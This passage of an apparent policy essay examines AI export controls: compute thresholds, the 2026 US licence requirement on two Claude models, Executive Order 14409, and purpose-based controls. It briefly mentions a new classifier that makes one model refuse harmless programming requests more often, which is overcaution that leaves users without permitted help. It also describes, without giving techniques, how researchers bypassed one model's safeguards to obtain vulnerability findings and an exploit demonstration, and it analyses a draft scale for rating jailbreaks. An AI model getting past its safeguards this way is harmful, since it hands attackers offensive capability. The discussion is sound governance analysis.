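D = 10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.67 × 10¹³ tokens

That is about 17 trillion tokens. An Nvidia H200 can perform at most about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If the developer gets 40% of that, the run takes 2.9 million chip-days, or 97 days on 30,000 chips. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $140 million. A developer would not do a run this large by accident, and it would be hard to hide from the companies that supply the chips and electricity.

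The formula is harder to apply to newer designs. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the weights in use gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, while counting all of them gives 6.0 × 10²⁵, 18 times as much. The lower figure is correct because the unused weights add no operations. Reinforcement learning also complicates the count, because the model uses computation to generate attempts as well as to learn from them. The Bureau's notes required exporters to count "all steps" of training, which probably included generating those attempts.

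An exporter or inspector who has only a model's file can count the weights but not the training tokens, so they have to rely on the developer's records for the token count.

### What 4E091 covered

The entry covered the weights of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. The count included later training, such as fine-tuning, but not data collection or preparation. The Bureau called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for performance and said it would consider better measures as they became available.

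The Bureau chose a threshold of 10²⁶ operations partly for practical reasons. The weights of models below that threshold were already stored around the world, and foreign developers offered similar models, so controlling them would have achieved little. Government experts also expected the next generation of models, trained with around 10²⁶ operations, to make dangerous activities significantly easier. This was a forecast, and the Bureau cited no tests showing that a particular danger began at that number.

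Exporters needed a licence to send weights to any country, and the Bureau would normally have refused one except for the United States' closest partners. However, companies based in 18 partner countries could receive weights without a licence if they met security conditions. The rule also applied to weights that foreign companies had trained abroad on controlled American chips.

The Bureau exempted published weights from the licence requirement. In January 2025 it knew of no open-weight model above the threshold, and it judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. The exemption followed the usual American treatment of published technology, but it had the odd result that a developer could publish its weights for everyone without a licence even if it needed one to send them to a single company in Brazil.

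The Bureau also wanted to exempt closed-weight models weaker than the best open-weight model, since nobody would have a reason to steal them. The entry defined this exemption by the number of operations used in training. Officials would identify the most capable open-weight model using an aggregate of widely used benchmarks, then estimate how many training operations someone would need to match it with the most efficient published methods. Any closed-weight model trained with fewer operations was exempt.

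An entry based on compute therefore still required officials to compare capabilities. Converting that comparison back into operations could also give the wrong answer. Suppose that matching the best open-weight model takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations with published methods. A company with secret methods that are three times as efficient trains a closed-weight model with 2 × 10²⁶. Its model is as good as one trained with 6 × 10²⁶ operations by published methods, so it is stronger than any open-weight model, but it is exempt because it took fewer than 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train.

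To give exporters certainty, the Bureau added that the estimate "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements". The effective threshold could rise as open-weight models improved, but it could not fall below 10²⁶, even if developers learned to build the same model with a tenth of the computation.

Anyone could fine-tune an open-weight model and stay exempt, as long as the additional training used no more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the training operations, whichever was higher. The Bureau's introduction to the rule gave the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵, but the entry itself was binding. It was also unclear what the 25% was a percentage of, because the entry referred to operations "defined in Note 2" and had two notes with that number, one on how to count operations and one on the exemption for weaker models. The allowance was generous either way, since 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations would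 cost $35 million at the prices assumed above.

The Bureau wrote that its strategy concerned the physical location of model weights and large groups of chips, and that it was placing no new restrictions on using models through applications or programming interfaces. A customer in a country that could not receive a model's weights could still send the model questions. The Commerce Department took the opposite position on two Anthropic models in June 2026.

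### Whether the entry was ever in force

Some sources describe the AI Diffusion Rule as "rescinded" in May 2025 and others as "not enforced". The confusion comes from the Commerce Department's own wording. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters did not have to comply until 15 May. Two days before that deadline, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) "announced a rescission", promised a regulation to formalise it, and said that officials had instructions not to enforce the rule. Another version of the statement, dated 12 May, used "initiated" instead of "announced". Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), a law firm's summary, uses "rescinds" in its headline but only "initiated a rescission" in its text.

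The press release could not itself repeal the regulation. On 26 February 2026 the Bureau sent the White House a rule for review that would have rescinded parts of the framework, but it withdrew the rule on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the announcement.

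On 12 May 2026, GAO concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect, because the Commerce Department had only planned to rescind it. GAO also found that the decision not to enforce the rule was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress before they take effect. The department had argued that it was only using its discretion over enforcement. GAO replied that agencies may set priorities among cases, but that this announcement suspended every exporter's obligations at once.

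After the decision, the law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking transactions against the rule, even though nobody was enforcing it. The firm noted that the Bureau had not submitted its announcement to Congress, and that the government has five years to bring a case over an export violation.

The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026. It kept a few provisions on chips, but Morrison Foerster confirms that it removed 4E091. The entry had been law for 22 months, and exporters were supposed to comply with it for the last 18. Because the Bureau never enforced it, there is no record of how well an export control based on training compute works.

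### The European and Californian thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can correct a misleading count in either direction, by accepting a developer's argument that its model is an exception or by designating a model below the threshold on evidence such as benchmark results, autonomy or the number of users.

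California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations of training compute, including later fine-tuning. Developers of models above the threshold must publish a report when they release one and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

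Neither law requires a developer to get permission before it releases a model. If either threshold covers a harmless model, the developer spends some time and money on tests and paperwork. Under 4E091, the same mistake could have blocked an export.

Applying the formula to models with published figures shows how the thresholds sort them:

| Model | Weights in use per token | Training tokens | Approximate operations |
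| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Evo 2, largest version (2025) | 40 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Falcon 180B (2023) | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| The invented model above | 1 trillion | 17 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |

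Of the real models, only Llama 3.1 405B is above the European threshold, and none is above the Californian one. The European presumption therefore applies to Llama 3.1 405B but not to DeepSeek-V3, which came out five months later and beat it on most of the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, with less than a tenth of the training compute.

### How compute and capability come apart

Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, made the best-known case against these thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold will probably fail to identify the dangerous models. In one of her examples, much smaller models, including Llama 3 8B, outperformed Falcon 180B within about a year. By the formula, training Llama 3 8B took about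 a fifth as much compute as training Falcon 180B.

Better training methods are one reason for this. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho and colleagues, estimated that the computation needed to reach a given performance level had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in January 2025 would have taken about 1.5 × 10²⁵ when the Bureau removed 4E091. At the prices assumed earlier, its cost would have fallen from $140 million to $21 million.

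A threshold is harder to apply to distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers. 4E091 included a rule for this. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the exporter had to add the operations that went into producing the data. If that other model was closed-weight, the exporter also had to add the operations used to train it. A model that learned mainly from a leading closed-weight model could therefore have crossed the threshold immediately.

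But distillation can work with far less than 10%. DeepSeek's distilled model with 32 billion weights started from an open-weight model that Alibaba had trained on up to 18 trillion tokens. DeepSeek then trained it on about 800,000 examples. If each had 5,000 tokens and the model saw them twice, the examples made up less than 0.05% of its training. Even with a closed-weight teacher, the entry would have ignored the teacher's contribution. The exporter might also have been unable to do the calculation, since developers of closed-weight models often keep their training compute secret.

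Fine-tuning a model for a dangerous purpose takes little compute. Fine-tuning on DeepSeek's examples would have taken about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations, roughly 1/16,000 of the allowance in 4E091. A threshold low enough to catch fine-tuning of that size would also catch many harmless projects.

Thresholds for training compute also leave out the compute used to run a model. A model performs about two operations per weight for each token it reads or writes. For a model with a trillion weights in use, a run of 50 million tokens takes about 10²⁰ operations, a millionth of a training threshold of 10²⁶. Yet in AISI's tests, the best models completed much longer security tasks when allowed runs of that length.

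Hooker also objected that a single compute threshold suits some kinds of model badly. Training Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute and its partners, took about 1/45 of 10²⁶ operations, and researchers used models from the same family to design working viruses that infect bacteria. American officials had anticipated this problem. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, required reports on general models above 10²⁶ operations but set the threshold at 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The lower threshold works only because the drafters had a particular danger in mind, so regulators still face the difficulty of naming dangerous capabilities in advance.

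Hooker recommended setting compute thresholds that move with each year's models and combining compute with other measures in an index of risk.

### Compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), AI governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended the thresholds only as an initial filter to pick out models for closer examination. Regulators would then use evaluations and other evidence to decide what a developer must do about a particular model.

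Training compute has several practical advantages over other measures. It tends to rise with capability, and a developer can estimate it before training, when there is still time to prepare. Outsiders can check it to some extent through purchases of chips and cloud services. Because compute is expensive to increase, a threshold mostly affects companies that can afford to comply and spares universities and small firms. Benchmark scores lack most of these advantages, and a developer can deliberately lower them.

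Most of Hooker's objections to a compute threshold matter less when it is used to choose which models to evaluate than when it is used to make the final decision. If the threshold flags a harmless model, an evaluator finds that out. Heim and Koessler also accept that regulators will have to update the threshold and add other criteria. Hooker's examples of small models that outperform large ones are a more serious objection, because nobody is prompted to examine the models that fall below the threshold. The EU AI Act lets the Commission designate such models as posing systemic risk, but the Commission has to know about them first.

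### How well compute still tracks capability

Recent evidence gives mixed support for using training compute as a substitute for capability. *Is There "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, compared the training compute and benchmark scores of 809 models released between 2022 and 2025. Among the most capable models, greater training compute explained 80 to 90% of the differences in performance. Among less capable models, better methods allowed developers to reach a given score with much less compute. Within a single company, some models were more than 40 times as compute-efficient as others.

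In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested well-known improvements in training methods on small models. These improvements accounted for only a small part of the efficiency gains that earlier studies had estimated. Much of the rest came from methods whose advantage grows with compute. If that is right, small developers have gained less from better algorithms than the eight-month halving time implies, and large training runs still matter a great deal.

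Reinforcement learning has weakened the link between training compute and capability among the most advanced models. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was the stronger model. The faster improvement in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 is harder to interpret. If it came from larger training runs, compute was still a good guide to capability. If it came mainly from better methods, anyone relying on a compute threshold based on older models would underestimate what the new ones can do.

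On this evidence, training compute is a fairly good way to find the few most capable general-purpose models in a given year, but a poor guide to whether a model below the threshold is safe. It gets worse at the latter the longer the threshold stays the same.

### Whether a proxy answers the argument

One objection to the case against listing capabilities is that some fact about a model might both determine whether an entry applies and be a reasonable guide to the danger. Training compute certainly meets the first condition. Developers know it, two competent people with the same records should arrive at nearly the same figure, and nothing a user types changes it. An entry based on it would avoid the disputes over prompts, scaffolds and budgets.

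Training compute is a worse guide to danger than the proxies on existing control lists. A rocket's calculated maximum range puts an upper limit on what its owner can do with it, but training compute puts no such limit on what a model can be used for. Molecular structure is an imperfect guide to a chemical's toxicity, but it is no worse a guide now than when the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules were written. Training compute becomes less reliable over time because the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability keeps falling.

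Officials who set a compute threshold must choose between covering a fixed level of capability and covering only the leading models. To keep covering models that can do what a 10²⁶ model could do in January 2025, they would have to cut the number by nearly two-thirds every year, if Ho and colleagues' estimate holds. The entry would soon cover models from many developers, including some models whose weights are already public. To cover only the leading models, officials would have to raise the number, because the computation used to train those models grew four- to fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's estimate. Older models would then fall below the threshold even though they were as dangerous as before. The drafters of 4E091 chose to cover only the leading models, on the reasonable ground that a control on widely available models achieves nothing.

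A compute threshold is useful because it lets a government list models even though it cannot list their capabilities. But the threshold does not distinguish a model that can break codes from one that cannot, and officials still need capability tests to decide whether to grant a licence for the models it covers.

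## The US export controls on two Claude models in June 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that named two of its AI models and required a licence before any foreign person could access them. The department did not use a compute threshold or any other entry on the Commerce Control List. According to Rozenshtein, this was the first time a government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. The controls lasted 18 days. Enough is public about what prompted the letter that anyone can try to draft a list entry to cover the same concern.

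### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look dangerous. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive computer security.

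Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Their report reached the government.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence for any export or transfer of either model to a foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a bypass.

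The department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company without a published rule. The law firm Mayer Brown reports that the department relied on two legal grounds. One is a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The other is an end-use control for items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The firm accepts that the models' reported abilities give that worry a factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for using such grounds to require a licence for every foreign person anywhere. It was also already doubtful whether access to a model is an export.

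### The exemption, the lifting of controls and the lawsuit

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. It exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but gave no exemption for Fable 5. For the next few days, some customers could therefore use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, while Fable 5 remained unavailable to all customers. This makes sense as a control on users, because the government knew who the partners were. A control list entry describing what the models can do could not have separated them this way.

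Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse harmless programming requests more often. If 1% of attempts still got through, independently of one another, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But Anthropic says the few replies that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

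The department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day. S&P Global (2026) calls the decision a partial reversal, perhaps because Mythos 5 stayed limited to organisations the government had approved.

By then a customer, Legion LegalTech, had challenged the letter in court. The company makes software for drafting and managing legal cases, employs developers in Canada, and was building Fable 5 into its products. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion filed its complaint in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to vacate the order. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line': The US government is being sued*, the company argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in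 Law360*, a notice from its own law firm. No court therefore decided whether the department had the power it used.

### The dispute over the evidence

Anthropic says that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. It named three models for the first claim and eight for the second:

| Model | Developer | Found the same vulnerabilities | Reproduced the exploit demonstration |
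| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | Not stated | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | Not stated | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | Not stated | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | Not stated | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | Not stated | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2.7 | Moonshot | Yes | Yes |

This account comes from Anthropic, a party to the dispute with a strong commercial interest in getting its models back. Its announcement omits how many attempts each model had and whether the testers pointed the models to the relevant part of the code, which could make the task much easier. The company also described the vulnerabilities as minor and previously known, so some of the models may have been trained on descriptions of them. If so, the other models' success would be less impressive and Fable 5's less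 alarming.

Rozenshtein gives the government's side as told by David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic demonstrated the bypass, which enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused.

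Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, answered questions about the letter before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs in July. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House beforehand. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this, according to S&P Global. He testified that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call. When a committee member asked whether the Bureau had done that evaluation, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body elsewhere in the department. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which review licence applications, had not reviewed the letter, and Kessler said they did not have to.

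The evaluation does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot compare it with Anthropic's tests. Anthropic says CAISI has since tested both the old and new safeguards and considers them extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic is reporting CAISI's view accurately, that view is hard to reconcile with a decision that treated the old safeguards as inadequate.

Both sides could agree on what the Amazon researchers obtained and still disagree about the danger. Anthropic judged the bypass by its results. The government had reason to worry about what else the bypass might give access to, because the model underneath Fable 5's safeguards is also the model in Mythos 5. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If the bypass had given access to all of those capabilities, it would hardly matter what Haiku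 4.5 could do.

Anthropic replies that the technique unlocked only routine defensive work, which Fable 5 had been blocking as a precaution. On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better case about the outputs in the report. It is less certain how much a more determined user could have obtained, because testing a bypass gives only a lower bound on what it can unlock.

### An entry for the reported behaviour

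The letter named two products and did not describe any function. This made it quick to write and easy to apply, since nobody had to test a model to know whether it was covered. The letter also didn't cover other models with similar abilities, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict them. Anthropic could not work out from two names how to change its products so that the controls would no longer apply. By contrast, when the Bureau restricted Nvidia's A100, Nvidia could read the entry and design a chip that fell outside it.

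A first attempt at a functional entry might be:

> AI models capable of identifying vulnerabilities in computer source code and producing code that demonstrates how to exploit at least one of them.

If "capable of" means what it does in the missile annex, an ability counts even when the owner has never used it. The entry would then cover both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whatever their safeguards. By Anthropic's account it would also cover Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, and very probably the other five models in the table, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. American developers would need licences for a large part of what they sell abroad. Foreign customers could turn to Kimi instead, since Moonshot publishes the weights of its leading models.

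Officials could narrow the entry to previously unknown vulnerabilities. This would describe the danger better, because an attacker gains most from a flaw that nobody has fixed. But if Anthropic is right that the flaws in Amazon's report were already known, the narrower entry would not cover the behaviour that prompted the letter.

Regulators could instead limit the entry to models whose safeguards someone has bypassed. Fable 5 would then have been unlisted on 9 June, listed once the Amazon researchers succeeded, and perhaps unlisted again when the new classifier came into use, even though its weights stayed the same. Anthropic suspects that no developer can make a model completely resistant to bypasses. If so, the entry would eventually cover every model with safeguards, but not a model released without any, because it would have nothing to bypass.

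Any of these versions would also cover defenders, because people who fix software routinely find flaws and demonstrate that they are exploitable. Project Glasswing exists to help them do this. The intrusion software entries had the same problem, and their drafters ended up relying on exceptions for particular users and purposes.

### An entry for the strongest model only

An entry that covers Mythos 5 and leaves out Opus 4.8 has to set a level of skill. It might read:

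> AI models that, with safeguards disabled and a budget of $1,000 per target, find and exploit at least 50% of the vulnerabilities in the reference set.

The safeguards have to be off because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would otherwise score differently despite sharing the same underlying model. The $1,000 and 50% figures are invented, and officials could choose others. To choose well, they would need to know how far Mythos 5 is ahead of the next-best model under the same conditions. Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5 is the best does not include the size of its lead.

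Suppose Mythos 5 can exploit 60% of such vulnerabilities and the runner-up 45%, and the reference set contains 200. The runner-up's expected score is 90, with a standard deviation of about 7, so it has roughly a 9% chance of reaching 100 and being listed by luck. With 1,000 vulnerabilities, that chance falls below 0.1%. But if the runner-up's true rate were 49%, it would still have about a 27% chance of being listed with 1,000 vulnerabilities.

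The reference set would have to contain only unpublished flaws, because a model might have learned about published ones in training. A government that kept 1,000 unpublished flaws in real software secret would leave the users of that software exposed. If it told the makers, they would fix the flaws and publish the details, and the government would need new ones. Testers could plant flaws in software written for the test, but these may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

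A simulated network avoids the problem because nobody depends on it. AISI's Zero Energy, for example, separated GPT-5.6 Sol from GPT-6 Astra about as clearly as a regulator could want. But once all the leading models succeed, the test can no longer identify the strongest, and AISI has to build a harder network.

The strongest model also changes over time. In early September, Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported that OpenAI was about to release Astra, the first model it had placed at its "critical" level for computer security. As with a compute threshold, officials would therefore have to choose between controlling more and more models and lifting the controls on Mythos 5 once a better model appeared.

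### Scoring the bypass

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show that a customer's access to dangerous abilities can depend as much on safeguards as on the model. Anthropic is therefore working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a scale for rating how severe a jailbreak is. Developers and governments had no agreed way to judge this when the Amazon report arrived.

Anthropic distinguishes three broad kinds. A minor jailbreak unblocks requests that the classifiers refuse only as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of them. The company says nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by 30 June. The draft scale then scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

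- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond tools that are already widely available, including weaker AI models.
- Breadth is the number of different offensive tasks for which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponisation is high if the technique works on the first or second try, and low if it takes skilled prompting and many attempts.
- Discoverability is high if anyone can find the technique online, and low if it takes specialist knowledge.

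If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon jailbreak scores low on capability gain, because Haiku 4.5 could produce the same demonstration. It also scores low on breadth, because it unblocked one kind of request. If Sacks is right that it put a cyber weapon in users' hands, at least its capability gain score should be high. The scale would show the two sides which measurement they disagree about, though it would not resolve the disagreement. In June they argued publicly about whether a finding was "narrow" or grave without agreeing on what either word meant.

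Anthropic has not yet explained how the four scores in the draft combine, or at what total a government should act. It promises immediate measures for the most severe class, and gives the example of a jailbreak that someone is already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. Most of the difficult decisions would concern jailbreaks much less severe than that. The developers drafting the scale would also be scoring failures of their own products.

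A jailbreak's score for capability gain would fall over time even if the jailbreak stayed the same, because widely available tools improve. This is reasonable for deciding which problem to fix first, and it resembles the Bureau's decision to relax controls on drones that buyers could get elsewhere. The scale is of little use for open-weight models, because users can remove the refusals instead of jailbreaking them.

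### Executive Order 14409

President Trump had already ordered work on a threshold for dangerous models when the Commerce Department sent its letter. On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They were also to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the NSA director decides whether a particular model is covered.

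The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. The framework lets a developer ask whether a model it is working on is covered and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose those partners together. Under the order, none of this authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

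The order is closer to a functional list entry than the Commerce Department's letter was, because it names a kind of ability, calls for a test and sets a threshold. It is limited to computer security, so it would not cover a model for being exceptionally good at designing pathogens.

An official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people who had attended briefings, reported that a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. None of these people had seen a clear definition of "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The framework leaves out open-weight models, though officials told companies they were considering including them (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026). A lobbyist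 quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said a voluntary arrangement was never going to be the right tool for models such as Kimi K3. Kimi K2.7, which Anthropic says reproduced everything in Amazon's report, would also fall outside the framework because it has open weights.

The White House let selected companies comment on a draft of the framework and showed them the final version in early August, but did not let them scan or photograph it. In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quoted one source's summary of the definition as "you know what I mean". The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed the models it covers among the things outsiders did not know. Apparently the White House has not published it since. The November rule from BIS did not clarify which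 models the framework covers, since it dealt with chips and data centres.

### Complying with a secret threshold

There are good reasons to keep a benchmark secret. If the tasks were public, developers could train on them, and scores would no longer reflect general ability. A developer that knew the exact threshold could adjust a model to score just below it. Publishing the tasks might also reveal which weaknesses the NSA knows about in other people's systems.

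These reasons apply more strongly to the test questions than to the threshold. An examining board can publish the syllabus and the pass mark while keeping the questions secret until the exam. Similarly, the government could announce that the list covers any model that breaks into a hardened network without help in half of its attempts, describe the permitted budget, and keep the network itself secret. A developer could then build a similar network and estimate how its model would do.

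Without that information, a developer cannot classify its own model, and self-classification is how American export controls normally work. Two competent people also could not check each other's classification of the same model, because only the NSA has the test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models by it, so no outsider with the technical knowledge can catch mistakes. It recommends that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations, because these centres already have secure premises and do not depend on money from AI developers. This would help with errors in the test, but a developer that has never seen the threshold still could not classify its own model.

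A developer can still comply if it can ask for a ruling before release. This is practical for a few large companies that each release a handful of important models a year. OpenAI submitted Astra, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the review a "productive process". Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports a worry that companies outside the briefings may not volunteer, because they know too little about what they would be joining. A ruling on one model is also of little use for predicting the ruling on the next, or on a version that a customer has fine-tuned.

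This is less serious in theory because the framework is voluntary, but developers have reason to doubt that it is voluntary in practice. On 25 June, before the framework was finished, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. OpenAI launched it in that form the next day and received approval for a broad release in July. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know the Bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the order's procedure.

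The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only. The think tank strongly opposes the administration, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute makes much the same complaint in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI might have agreed to a limited launch without pressure, so its cooperation does not prove coercion. Still, a company that had just watched Anthropic lose two products for over two weeks would find a request to limit its launch hard to refuse.

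A secret threshold can therefore help officials decide whom to contact, but it cannot replace a list entry. An entry binds even exporters the government has never contacted, because they can read it and compare it with what they sell. It would be unfair to penalise an exporter for exceeding a threshold that officials had kept secret. Officials would first have to notify each company about each model, which the Commerce Department could already do by letter.

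### A temporary list category

Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could make the threshold public without waiting for an international agreement. Once the department has identified technical parameters that the worrying models share, it could publish a control in the 0Y521 series, the temporary category that the Bureau used for geospatial AI software in 2020. All developers would then know the threshold instead of having to infer it from letters to their competitors.

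The category suits AI models better than a permanent entry in one respect, because its entries expire. A threshold that had come to cover ordinary models would lapse unless someone decided to keep it. The Bureau could also act alone at first and seek support from Wassenaar's other members later, though this approach apparently failed for the geospatial software.

But officials would still have to supply the parameters. An exporter could check the geospatial software against its manual, but no manual lists how many unknown vulnerabilities a general-purpose model can exploit. A published entry could not refer to the classified benchmark unless the government declassified at least the threshold and the test conditions. The government could instead use a score on a public test and keep the NSA's version to detect models trained on the public one. At the average rate in its loss data, OpenAI alone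 would produce about three new models before the entry's first renewal, so the Bureau would probably have to reconsider the score within the first year.

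## What can be controlled instead of a listed capability

If officials cannot keep a list entry for capabilities up to date, they can instead forbid certain purposes, refuse certain customers, supervise the companies that train the models, or list only models that do one job. Treaties, regulations and company policies already contain versions of most of these controls. Such controls avoid much of the trouble with discreteness, identification and fixed function, but someone usually still has to find out what the model can do.

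### The general purpose criterion

Under Article II of OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for one, counts as a chemical weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities fit that purpose. Diplomats call this rule the general purpose criterion, and it applies whether or not the chemical is listed in the treaty's schedules. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not depend on toxicity; and law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

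Chlorine, for instance, is on none of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. A waterworks may hold the tonnes it needs to disinfect a city's water, but a cylinder of the same gas dropped on a town is a chemical weapon. The convention's condition on quantities matters when nobody can prove intent, because a small laboratory would struggle to justify fifty tonnes of chlorine as research.

The treaty defines a toxic chemical by its capability, as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. This definition is so broad that it covers table salt, which can kill in a large enough dose. The drafters could leave it that broad because the treaty's permitted purposes exempt nearly everything people do with chemicals.

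The schedules largely determine what is inspected under the Convention, but the ban itself depends on purpose. The Convention describes the schedules as lists of chemicals identified "for the application of verification measures". Article VI requires each state to ensure that people on its territory use toxic chemicals, scheduled or not, only for permitted purposes. To verify this, the state must subject scheduled chemicals, the plants that handle them and certain other plants to declarations and inspections.

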